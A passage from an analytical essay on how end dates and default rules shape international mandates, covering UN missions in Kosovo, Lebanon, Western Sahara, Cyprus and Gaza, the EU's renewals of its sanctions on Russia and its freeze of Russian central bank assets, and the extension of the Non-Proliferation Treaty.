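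In October 2026, at one of the Council's twice-yearly meetings on Kosovo, the American deputy ambassador, Tammy Bruce, asked for UNMIK to close. Blic's *Misiju UNMIK-a zatvoriti!* (2026), from the Serbian newspaper, reports that she argued the United Nations could use the resources better elsewhere. Russia wanted a stronger mission, according to Newsmax Balkans' *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026), and Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026) reports that China also opposed closure. Serbia's foreign minister called UNMIK "essential", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock*. For Serbia and Russia, much of the mission's value is probably symbolic, because its presence implies that the Council has not accepted Kosovo's independence.

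Russia or China could veto a resolution to close UNMIK, and apparently no member has put one to a vote. The United States has some influence through the budget, which the General Assembly approves and no state can veto. But many of the Assembly's members do not recognise Kosovo either, and they might see a large cut as taking sides.

Paragraph 19 has also protected KFOR, NATO's force in Kosovo. If KFOR's authority had needed yearly renewal, Russia could have vetoed any renewal since 1999, and would have had a strong motive to do so after its relations with NATO collapsed in 2022. Kosovo's government would surely have invited the troops to stay, but Serbia, which regards Kosovo as its own territory, would have had a better case for calling them an occupying force. The Western drafters of 1999 got lasting authority for KFOR, but the same paragraph prevents the United States from closing the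 civil mission.

### Lebanon: "extend for a final time"

The Council sent the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in March 1978 to confirm Israel's withdrawal after an invasion and help the Lebanese government regain control of the south. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, the Council enlarged the force through Resolution 1701 and told it to help the Lebanese army keep the border area free of other armed groups. By 2025 the Council had been renewing the mandate for 47 years.

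In June 2025 the Lebanese government asked the Security Council to extend UNIFIL's mandate for another year, and the Secretary-General supported the request, according to UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025). The United States wanted the mission to end. According to Noun's *UNIFIL to leave Lebanon at the end of 2026*, the risk of an American veto led the Council to make the extension the last one. France, which drafted the resolution, got the United States to agree to sixteen more months and a further year for the withdrawal, as L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission until end of 2026* (2025) reports. On 28 August, three days before the mandate would have lapsed, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2790, which extended it "for a final time" until 31 December 2026.

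The acting American ambassador, Dorothy Shea, told the Council that "the first 'I' in UNIFIL stands for interim", according to the United Nations (2025). She argued that Lebanon's situation was radically different from a year earlier and that the government could now take on more responsibility. Hezbollah had lost most of its leadership in the 2024 war, which ended in a ceasefire that November. Israel's representative said the force had failed because Hezbollah had built up a huge arsenal in the south, some of it close to UNIFIL positions. This criticism is partly fair, but UNIFIL's job was to help the Lebanese army, which had done little to disarm Hezbollah before 2025.

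At least six members that voted yes had reservations about the result. Britain regretted that the Council had not based its decision on an assessment of the withdrawal's effects. Pakistan pointed out that Lebanon had not asked for the withdrawal, and China blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member".

China's complaint is useful evidence of a pocket veto. Pocket vetoes are hard to document, according to Security Council Report, because members usually circulate a draft as a Council document only when they expect to adopt it. The vote on Resolution 2790 alone shows no sign of disagreement.

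The American threat worked because UNIFIL's mandate would have lapsed if the Council had adopted nothing by 31 August. France could therefore get only terms that the United States preferred to an immediate end. Those terms were fairly generous, presumably because a sudden departure would also have hurt the Lebanese government, which the United States was trying to strengthen. Under a clause like the one for Kosovo, the United States would have needed nine votes for closure and no veto from France, Russia or China.

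The word "final" does not bind the Council, which could still extend the mandate before 31 December 2026 if nine members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed it. But the wording has had a practical effect. Planners and troop-contributing countries have spent more than a year preparing to leave, and each month of preparation makes an extension harder to carry out.

The Council chose the date before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Hezbollah then resumed rocket attacks, and Israel invaded Lebanon in March. Israel now holds a "security zone" about ten kilometres deep along the border, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026). On 5 November UNIFIL confirmed that it would start leaving at the end of the year, although Lebanon was still asking for an extension.

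About 7,500 UNIFIL troops remain, and roughly 1,000 will leave each month, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, which summarises a report by Defense News. UNIFIL must return its positions to the Lebanese authorities, but most of them are in areas where Israeli forces are present and the Lebanese army is not, so some handovers may be only on paper. UNIFIL's spokesman said in late November that the force had not yet transferred any positions, according to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*. UA.News expects the withdrawal to last until September 2027, three months longer than originally planned.

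Lebanon wants another force with a United Nations mandate, Kossaify (2026) reports in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*. Israel and the United States oppose another international military force in the south, according to Israel National News, and in November the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a replacement. Later that month, all fifteen Council members issued a statement supporting UNIFIL. Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the support extended beyond 31 December, the Council's president, Latvia's ambassador, said "I will not comment on that".

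Libnanews' *UNIFIL* points out that Resolution 1701 will stay in force after UNIFIL leaves. The Council's demands on Israel and Lebanon will therefore continue without the force that monitored them, much as the sanctions on North Korea continued after the panel that reported on breaches ended. One proposal is to expand the United Nations Truce Supervision Organization, which already has observers in Lebanon. The Council set up that mission in 1948 without an end date, so no single member can close it, but UA.News notes that the Council would have to decide on the expansion.

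Greece argued in August 2025 that the mandate's end should have depended on conditions. The Council could, for instance, have decided that UNIFIL would leave once the Secretary-General reported that Israeli troops had withdrawn and the Lebanese army had deployed in their place. The force would then have remained through the 2026 war. It might also have remained for decades, since Israel or Hezbollah could have prevented the conditions from being met. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed such a clause.

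### Missions that lost their renewal

Permanent members have sometimes ended missions for reasons that had little to do with whether the missions were working. From 1992 about a thousand United Nations soldiers watched Macedonia's borders with Serbia and Albania to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. In January 1999 Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. China vetoed the renewal on 25 February, saying that the mission had achieved its purpose. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia a month later, more than 300,000 refugees crossed from Kosovo into Macedonia, and in 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian government for several months. A thousand soldiers could hardly have prevented all of this, but they might have slowed the flow of weapons over the border.

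In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the police mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers protected from the new International Criminal Court. Within two weeks the Council granted a one-year exemption, and the mission continued. China was probably not seeking a similar deal over Macedonia, since it used its veto only after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan.

About 130 United Nations observers had monitored a ceasefire between Georgia and its breakaway region of Abkhazia since 1993. Russia fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and then recognised Abkhazia as independent. In June 2009 Russia vetoed even a two-week extension of the observers' mandate because the draft referred to an earlier resolution that affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity, and the observers left. European Union monitors had arrived in Georgia the previous autumn, but the Abkhaz authorities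 have never let them into Abkhazia, so the region lost its international military observers.

A continuation rule might not have helped much here, because the observers needed the cooperation of Russia and the Abkhaz authorities to move around. A mission can keep its mandate and still be unable to work, though sanctions committees and expert panels face less of this risk.

The latest case is Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco mostly controls and where the Polisario Front seeks independence. The Council sent a mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum, which has never taken place. In October 2025 it renewed the mandate for a year by eleven votes to none, with three abstentions, and referred to Morocco's autonomy plan as a basis for negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025).

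A year later the members voted on two drafts, as they had over Mali. The American draft called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution, and would have closed the mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. It won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's draft, a plain one-year renewal, received three votes for, one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The American vote against it did not count as a veto, because the draft was already six votes short. The mandate expired the next day, 31 October 2026.

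Russia described its vote as "a life-saving veto, so to speak", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*. The veto prevented the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty, and the Polisario Front thanked Russia for that. But the mission ended six months sooner than it would have under the American draft, with no political mission to follow it. The Secretary-General's envoy remains because his post does not depend on the mission's mandate.

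Morocco seems to have gained the most, even though the resolution it wanted failed. The National's *UN begins shutting down Western Sahara peacekeeping mission after 35 years* (2026) reports that the royal palace welcomed the closure as a step towards removing the dispute from the Council's agenda. The Council has usually treated such a removal as procedural, so Russia might not be able to veto it. Under a continuation rule, the mission would have stayed in place when both drafts failed, and the Polisario Front would have been in a somewhat stronger position.

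### Cyprus and the claim that end dates make mandates temporary

Governments often defend end dates on the ground that they keep mandates temporary. The missions' first terms give a rough test of this:

| Mission | First term | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 1964 | Three months | More than 60 years |
| Lebanon, 1978 | Six months | Nearly 49 years by 31 December 2026 |
| Western Sahara, 1991 | Until a referendum planned for early 1992 | 35 years |
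| Georgia, 1993 | Six months | Almost 16 years |
| Kosovo, 1999 (continuation rule) | Twelve months | 27 years so far |

The Council sent the force to Cyprus in March 1964, after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In 1974 Turkey invaded in response to a coup backed by Greece's military government, and the force has since patrolled a buffer zone across the island. The Council renewed the force's mandate for a few months at a time and, from January 2023, for a year at a time. The original term was three months, and by the renewal of January 2025 the force had been in place for more than 60 years.

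Cyprus's government wants the force and pays about a third of its cost, and Greece also contributes. Turkey has objected that the Council renews the mandate without the consent of the Turkish Cypriot authorities, but Turkey has no veto. No permanent member has had a strong enough reason to end the mission, and any that ended it would risk being blamed for new fighting. In those conditions, a mission can last as long under a lapse rule as under a continuation rule.

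The regular votes on Cyprus gave the Council occasions to review the force, which has shrunk from more than 6,000 troops to about 800. However, the Council could have ordered the same reviews without an end date. In Resolution 1244, for example, it requested regular reports on Kosovo.

The best evidence for the claim comes from missions that closed by agreement. The Council ended its large operations in Sierra Leone in 2005, Côte d'Ivoire in 2017 and Liberia in 2018, after the wars were over, and the approaching end dates probably helped focus the planning. But all five permanent members accepted those closures, so the Council could also have voted to end the missions if their mandates had continued by default.

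An end date therefore makes a mandate easy to end, but not necessarily short. The missions in Georgia and Western Sahara ended after a permanent member changed its position, while the disputes they were meant to help settle remained unresolved. Governments that want a mission to last only until it has finished its task need a clause that refers to that task.

### Gaza: a lapse rule with one decider

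In October 2025 Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, agreed to a ceasefire based on a plan by President Trump. On 17 November the Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It welcomed the Board of Peace, a new body chaired by Trump, as a transitional administration for Gaza and authorised an international stabilisation force. The authorisations for the Board and the force end on 31 December 2027 unless the Council takes further action.

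The end date made it easier for Russia and China to abstain. Until the end of 2027, the United States can use a reverse veto to block any attempt to withdraw the authority. After that, either Russia or China can end it by vetoing its renewal. This fits Galbraith's argument about sunset clauses, though both also had other reasons to abstain, including several Arab governments' support for the text.

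Under its own charter, which its first members signed in Davos in January 2026, the Board also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November of that year. The first deadline is in 2027. The chairman can also dissolve it whenever he "considers necessary or appropriate".

As the charter is worded, the chairman alone decides on renewal, without a vote of the member states or the Executive Board and without any set criteria. The members cannot easily change this, because amending the chapter on dissolution requires their unanimous agreement and the chairman's confirmation. The chairman also has the final say on how to interpret the charter.

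Trump holds the post personally rather than as American president. He can remain chairman after he leaves office in January 2029, and he names his own successor. He can be replaced only if he resigns or the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapable of serving. A future American government might therefore have no formal power to end or save the Board.

As in the earlier worked example, the default rule matters little when one person decides. The chairman gets the outcome he wants under either rule, and since he can dissolve the Board at any time, the deadline gives him no extra power to end it. The rules differ only if he does nothing, for example because he is ill, undecided or in a dispute with a successor over who held the post on 21 November. The Board would then dissolve, whereas under a continuation rule it would carry on.

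Unlike a sunset clause in the Council, the Board's clause does not protect members that come to regret the mandate. A member state that objects to the Board can leave, but it cannot block a renewal or a dissolution. The deadline may increase the chairman's influence, since members that depend on the Board have a reason to satisfy him before each November.

A state's membership likewise lasts up to three years unless the chairman renews it. States that pay more than $1 billion in the first year are exempt from this limit, but the chairman can still remove them unless two thirds of the members object.

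At the end of 2027, the Board's role in Gaza will depend on two decisions:

| | The Council renews its authorisation | The Council does not renew |
|---|---|---|
| **The chairman renews the Board** | The Board continues in Gaza with the Council's authority | The Board continues as an organisation, without the Council's authority in Gaza |
| **The chairman does not renew** | The Council's authority remains, but the Board no longer exists | Both end |

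Trump will still be president then, so he will be able to prevent renewal in both places, as chairman and through the American veto in the Council. Russia and China will be able to end only the Council's authorisation. The effect of that would depend on the governments that send troops. Some of them, including Indonesia, wanted a United Nations mandate before they would take part.

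## The European Union: renewing sanctions on Russia every six months

Each of the European Union's 27 member states can veto sanctions, whereas only five governments hold a veto in the Security Council. For about a decade, the EU's sanctions on Russia expired every six months unless all the members agreed to renew them. They always did, but some asked for something in return. In December 2025 a majority of governments removed about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets from this cycle by adopting a measure with no end date.

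### Why one member could end the sanctions

The EU treats sanctions as foreign policy, so its treaties require ministers from the member states to adopt them unanimously in the Council of the European Union. A member that abstains does not block the decision, much as in the Security Council. The ministers then pass a regulation that binds banks and companies. The regulation needs only a qualified majority, which counts both member states and their populations, but the ministers cannot pass it without the unanimous decision.

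The EU imposed its main economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014 for one year and then renewed them for six months at a time. The treaties do not require terms that short, but short terms presumably made it easier for governments with close ties to Russia to agree. Unanimity let a single member end the sanctions by blocking renewal, but only because they had end dates.

The EU also keeps a list of people and organisations whose assets it has frozen. The list had its own six-month cycle, so the members faced four deadlines a year, in January, March, July and September.

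By the end of 2025, EU members had renewed the economic sanctions more than twenty times. If each of the 27 members had independently had a 1% chance of refusing at each vote, the probability of twenty renewals in a row would have been 0.99^540, or about 0.4%. For an even chance of twenty renewals, each member's probability of refusing would have had to be about 0.13% per vote. Members threatened to refuse much more often than that, but carrying out the threat was harder because a government that broke with the other 26 would still have needed their votes and money on nearly everything else.

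### What members got for their votes

In January 2025 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, threatened to block the renewal of the economic sanctions. Ukraine had just stopped the transit of Russian gas to central Europe, and he wanted it restored. He gave way days before the deadline, after the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised to continue talks with Ukraine about gas supplies. The transit did not resume. Hungary gained more in March 2025, when the EU removed four living people from its sanctions list, including a sister of the Russian-Uzbek billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

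A year later Slovakia threatened to oppose renewing the list unless the EU removed Usmanov himself and Mikhail Fridman, a founder of the Russian financial group Alfa. Slovakia eventually dropped the demand, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *UE a prelungit, până pe 15 septembrie, sancțiunile*. The EU extended the list to 15 September 2026 and removed seven people, five of whom had died. One of the two living people was Niels Troost, a Dutch oil trader, according to The Straits Times' *EU extends sanctions against people over Russia’s war on Ukraine*. It is unclear whether either of them was removed as a concession, because the EU reviews the names before each renewal.

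Orbán lost power that spring. In June the EU extended the economic sanctions for twelve months for the first time, a step he had repeatedly blocked, according to Darik News' *Европейският съюз удължи санкциите срещу Русия с дванадесет месеца*. Renewing the list became harder in September, although Ukraine's supporters had hoped it would become easier too.

Slovakia again asked for Usmanov and Fridman to be removed from the list. According to Il Foglio's *Brussels remains divided over sanctions against Russia* (2026), a compromise was close on 11 September, under which Slovakia would withdraw its request and the list would continue for six months. France then backed removing Usmanov, reportedly as part of a prisoner exchange with Azerbaijan. Luxembourg, which Fridman was suing for €15 billion over the freezing of his assets, wanted him removed as well. With the deadline a day away, the ambassadors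 extended the list by one week.

By the evening of 21 September, only Latvia opposed a deal to remove both men, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU fails to finalize Russia sanctions deal*. The next day it dropped its veto and abstained, according to *EU envoys back three-year extension of sanctions on Russia* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reports that Belgium also abstained. In exchange for the two removals, the members extended the rest of the list, which covers up to 3,000 people and organisations, by 36 months.

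Latvia could have vetoed the deal, but the whole list would then have lapsed, including the two names it wanted to keep. Under a continuation rule, it could have kept both men on the list by refusing to remove them, and France, Slovakia and Luxembourg would have had to persuade it to agree. The 36-month term puts Latvia close to that position, because the names stay on the list by default until September 2029 and removing one early requires a unanimous decision. Listed people can also ask the EU's courts to annul their listings, a remedy that people under Security Council sanctions lack.

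### The central bank's assets

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with the reserves of Russia's central bank. Most of the money, about €185 billion, is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The ban was part of the economic sanctions, so it would have lapsed if any member state had refused to renew them.

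This risk grew in late 2025, when the Commission proposed a "reparations loan" to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the concern that a single veto could force the EU to return the assets to Russia. Euroclear would then have owed Russia money that had already gone to Ukraine, and Belgium feared having to cover the gap. According to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025), an American-backed draft peace plan also provided for unfreezing the funds.

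On 12 December 2025 the ministers adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which prohibits any transfer of the Bank of Russia's assets or reserves. They relied on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" in a crisis. The article requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, and the European Parliament has no vote. NV, citing Politico, reports that a "very clear majority" supported the regulation in a written procedure. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

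The regulation has no end date. Under Article 6, the freeze ends only when three conditions are all met: Russia has stopped its war, it has paid Ukraine enough reparations to allow reconstruction without economic harm to the EU, and its actions "have objectively ceased to pose a serious risk" to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the regulation every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but the freeze does not depend on the outcome, just as the embargo on Iraq did not depend on the sixty-day reviews.

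A week after the vote, EU leaders decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion from joint borrowing instead of drawing on the frozen assets. The asset-funded loan that had made the regulation urgent did not go ahead, but the freeze remained.

### The objection that ministers misused Article 122

Legal scholars argue in *From Security to Economics* (2025), on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, that the freeze is primarily a foreign policy measure, so ministers could adopt it only by unanimity. In their view, ministers exceeded the EU's treaty powers by using an economic emergency clause. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, also questioned the plan's legality the day before the ambassadors agreed to it, according to Euractiv's *EU greenlights indefinite immobilisation of Russian assets*.

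The ministers argue in the regulation's preamble that money returned to Russia would pay for more sabotage, cyberattacks and drone incursions in member states and would prolong a war that has already cost the EU heavily. Governments spent more than €365 billion from 2022 to 2024 to shield households and companies from high energy prices. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the measure complements the sanctions because it has a different aim, the EU's economic stability.

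The economic harm is real, but almost any policy towards a hostile neighbour affects the economy at home. If that were enough, ministers could move most sanctions to majority voting. The release conditions also weaken the ministers' case, because an end to the war and reparations for Ukraine look like foreign policy aims. But Article 122 is broadly worded, and EU governments have used it in earlier crises, including for loans during the pandemic. Judges may also hesitate to second-guess governments about an emergency. The objection seems serious, but it is hard to predict whether it will succeed.

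Consent is a separate problem. Sievers and Daws defended the Iran snapback on the ground that all five permanent members had accepted it, and Caron's modified voting clause would also need their agreement. Hungary and Slovakia, by contrast, never agreed to give up their vetoes over the central bank's assets. The other EU members bypassed them by using a different treaty article, an option the Security Council does not have.

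The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS 2025) warns that outvoted members may retaliate by blocking other decisions that need unanimity. Hungary and Slovakia held up the renewal of the list three months later, but they had done the same before the regulation, so this is weak evidence of retaliation.

### The case in the EU's courts

On 27 February 2026 the Bank of Russia asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. The bank argues that the ministers bypassed the treaty article on sanctions by acting without unanimity, and that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of central banks, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets* (2026). In October the court allowed twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part in the case, РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС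 расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ* (2026) reports. The case was still pending in November 2026. In September an EU court had dismissed a separate Hungarian challenge to aid for Ukraine from the frozen assets, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026).

The Bank of Russia has also tried to recover the money at home. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank €200 billion in damages, and an appeal court upheld the order, as Эксперт's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* (2026) reports. In July EU ministers amended the sanctions so that European courts can order Russian claimants to stop enforcing such judgments abroad. The bank challenged that amendment in a second case in September.

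Annulling the regulation would not release the assets at once, because the economic sanctions also ban transactions with the reserves. A member would still have to refuse the next yearly renewal of those sanctions. While the regulation stands, refusing to renew the sanctions no longer frees the assets.

### Who can now block release

To end the freeze by a vote, the ministers need a proposal from the Commission and a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the EU's population. (The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* (2026) gives the population share as 55%, but that is the treaty's figure for the share of members.) The table compares this with the old rule and with an open-ended freeze under unanimity, which the ministers did not adopt:

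| Rule | If ministers take no decision | Vote needed | Who can block it | What blocking achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly renewal, until December 2025 | The ban on transactions ends | All members vote to renew or abstain | Any one member | Release |
| Regulation 2025/2600 | The assets stay frozen | 15 members with 65% of the population vote to release | 13 members, or at least four with more than 35% of the population | The freeze continues |
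| Open-ended freeze under unanimity | The assets stay frozen | All members vote to release or abstain | Any one member | The freeze continues |

No single state holds a reverse veto over the assets. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half of the EU's population but could not block release without a fourth member. Nine of Ukraine's firmest supporters (Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and the three Baltic states) have about 37% of the population and could block it together.

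Suppose each member independently had a 70% chance of favouring release. The chance that at least 15 of the 27 would favour it is about 96%, though the population requirement would lower this somewhat. If every member had a reverse veto and used it whenever it opposed release, the chance of release would be 0.7^27, or about 0.007%. The regulation thus makes release hard while most governments oppose it and fairly easy once most of them want it, which is roughly what Caron wanted for the Security Council.

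The exception is the Commission, which can keep the assets frozen even if a qualified majority of ministers wants to release them. Ministers can ask it for a proposal but cannot vote on release without one. Its 27 members, one from each state, decide by simple majority, so no government controls this power alone.

Article 6 leaves some doubt about whether releasing the assets always needs a vote. The freeze "shall cease to apply" when the three conditions are met, but the ministers are also supposed to amend the regulation to wind it down. If Russia claimed to have met the conditions and the Commission disagreed, the EU's courts could settle the question, whereas nobody had the authority to settle the dispute over the Iran snapback. The ministers could also release the assets before the conditions are met, for example as part of a peace agreement, by amending the regulation with the same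 majority.

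## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat: agreements that postponed the question of permanence

Founders who cannot agree on how long an arrangement should last can leave the decision to a later meeting, as the drafters of two agreements did in the 1960s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 required its parties to meet after twenty-five years and decide how much longer it would last. The 1964 agreement on Intelsat, an organisation for running communications satellites, set temporary terms and promised permanent ones later. The Intelsat agreement is quite clear about what would happen if the later decision never came, but the NPT is not.

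### Why the NPT was not permanent from the start

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, may keep their weapons. In return they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all parties agree to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy.

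The United States and the Soviet Union, the main drafters, wanted a treaty with no end date. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts that provided for "unlimited duration". Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the American arms control agency, points out in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that most earlier arms control treaties had no end date either.

Several of their allies and some neutral states objected. Italy's representative compared an unlimited treaty to "an iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Switzerland argued that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves for ever if the nuclear states failed to disarm. Italy and West Germany also feared that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep the option of a European nuclear force, according to Nielsen and Simpson (2004). Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who had worked on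 the treaty, explains that these two states relied on their alliance with the United States instead of having nuclear weapons, and did not want to make a permanent promise when that alliance was not permanent.

In October 1967 Italy proposed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty run for a fixed term and renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The treaty would have continued by default, and any party could have left easily at the end of a term. The two main drafters rejected this easy exit because the treaty already had a stricter one. A party could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests and explained those events to the Security Council.

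In January 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters offered a compromise that became Article X(2). Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a majority of the parties would decide at a conference whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the conference was due in 1995.

No state had a veto over the decision, even though the treaty gave five states special rights. An amendment, by contrast, needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's board. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who took part in the negotiations and wrote a history of the treaty in 1980, calls this a "double veto". Argentina complained at the time that the amendment rule was too rigid for a fast-moving technology. A representative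 of Dahomey, now Benin, thought a veto for nuclear-weapon states was legitimate in a treaty on nuclear disarmament, but not in one that mainly bound states without nuclear weapons.

These rules made the treaty easy to extend but nearly impossible to amend. In 1995 the members without nuclear weapons could outvote the five nuclear-armed members on how long the treaty would last, but they could not use the same vote to add a duty to disarm by a certain date. Graham argues that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension, because doing so would amount to amending the treaty.

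### What if the conference failed to decide?

Article X(2) does not state what happens if the conference never meets or cannot agree. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. India was not a party, but Nigeria was, and its representative also spoke of the treaty expiring in 1995.

Graham thought they were wrong and that the treaty would continue until a majority of the parties decided otherwise. He pointed out that Article X(2) offers only ways of continuing and does not mention termination. Egypt had accepted the text in February 1968 on condition that it could not allow termination after twenty-five years. Graham also found that no state had argued during the negotiations that the treaty would end if the conference failed. Shaker likewise concluded that the conference could not itself end the treaty, although it could choose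 a fixed period with no extension after it.

The legal scholar Georges Fischer, whom Graham cites, read the drafting history as allowing a majority to end the treaty after twenty-five years. Graham replies that a majority could do this only by voting for a short extension. He concedes that a one-week extension would technically comply with Article X(2), but thinks it would violate the article's spirit.

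Graham's reading also makes it unclear why the drafters listed indefinite continuation as something that needed a majority, if the treaty would have continued indefinitely without a decision. The best answer is probably that a decision would have settled the matter, whereas if the conference had failed, a later majority could still have set an end date. On balance Graham's case seems stronger, but "extended" is an odd word for something that would continue anyway.

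The legal question affected each side's bargaining power. If the treaty lapsed without a decision, opponents of permanence could threaten to block any majority, and the nuclear states would have to make concessions to win their votes. If it continued, a blocked conference would leave the nuclear states with almost everything they wanted. Graham worked for the government that stood to gain most from his reading, and he later led the American campaign for indefinite extension. He may have been right, but other governments had reason to be cautious about accepting his view. Since nobody could be sure whether the treaty would lapse, a failed conference was risky for both sides.

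### The options before the parties

By 1995 governments and lawyers had suggested several kinds of extension, which differed mainly in their default rule:

| Option | Who suggested it | What happens at the end of a period if the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and most of their allies | There are no periods, so the treaty continues |
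| One fixed period | Nigeria, for 10 to 15 years | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods, each starting only after a positive vote | South Africa, in January 1995 | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods that follow automatically unless the parties vote to stop | Bunn, for periods of 25 years | The treaty continues |

According to Selezneva (2025), in *Russian–American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, a South African delegate recalled that Mexico suggested a "red light" approach, under which a conference after another twenty-five years could decide to end the treaty. Some non-aligned states wanted an extension of only about two years, to press the nuclear powers to agree to a nuclear test ban.

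Bunn thought the two-year plan dangerous. The treaty provides for only one extension conference, so he saw a strong case that a second one would be illegal and that the treaty would end in 1997. He also thought that states that feared a neighbour's nuclear ambitions might prepare to build weapons while the treaty was still in force. Graham makes the same point about any treaty that is due to end unless the parties act. Sunset clauses have this drawback in agreements that restrain rivals, but much less so in the mandate of a peacekeeping mission or a panel of experts.

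Bunn's own option rested on the plural in "period or periods". If the conference simply approved two periods of twenty-five years, the result would be the same as one period of fifty, so the plural would add nothing. He therefore concluded that the drafters had meant periods that renew themselves unless the parties, as a group, stop the renewals. A later vote to stop would not count as a second extension conference, because the 1995 conference would already have approved the extension. Graham, by contrast, thought the conference could also require the parties to certify every twenty-five years that the treaty was working well. If Bunn was right about second conferences, the South African plan was legally doubtful, since each new period would need another vote to extend.

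Under either version, no single state could have ended the treaty, so the voting rule would have removed much of the danger that a lapse rule poses in the Security Council. But a proposal needed a majority of all the parties, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against. Only 58 of the 95 parties took part in the first review conference, in 1975, according to Shaker. At that attendance rate, a vote to extend would have needed support from about 83% of the states present. Poor attendance alone might have ended the treaty under a lapse rule, but it would have kept the treaty going under Bunn's version.

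### New York, 1995

The nuclear states other than China campaigned hard for indefinite extension. Britain, Russia and the United States began consultations in 1991, and France joined later. In September 1994 the American government still counted only 50 to 60 supporters, according to Selezneva, and Graham travelled to more than fifty countries to win votes. Shortly before the conference, a campaign group estimated that 79 states were in favour, 37 were leaning towards it, 23 were leaning against, 17 were opposed and 19 were undecided. A majority of those 175 states would have been 88.

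*The Washington Post* called the American effort "creative arms twisting". *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), by the British disarmament research group ACRONYM, reports that governments had used trade and aid to win support, and that some capitals had received almost weekly visits. Many non-aligned states asked for a secret ballot to protect governments from this pressure. Western and Eastern European states wanted an open one, which the ACRONYM paper notes is the norm in the United Nations. The conference opened on 17 April 1995 without a rule on which to use. A secret ballot would have protected weak states, but it would also have hidden their choices from their own citizens.

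More than a hundred parties belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, enough for a majority if they had voted together, but they had no common plan. ACRONYM observes that only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities, so for many governments the issue was remote and a promise of aid or trade mattered more. The Arab states concentrated on Israel, which had nuclear weapons but had not joined the treaty. South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, dropped its rolling plan after pressure from the American government and supported indefinite extension, but asked for stronger reviews and a set of principles on disarmament.

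Canada meanwhile collected signatures from more than a hundred states for a draft on indefinite extension. Even so, the supporters did not want to win narrowly. Bunn had warned that a bare majority might drive the losers to withdraw from the treaty, which relies on wide consent because its means of enforcement are limited.

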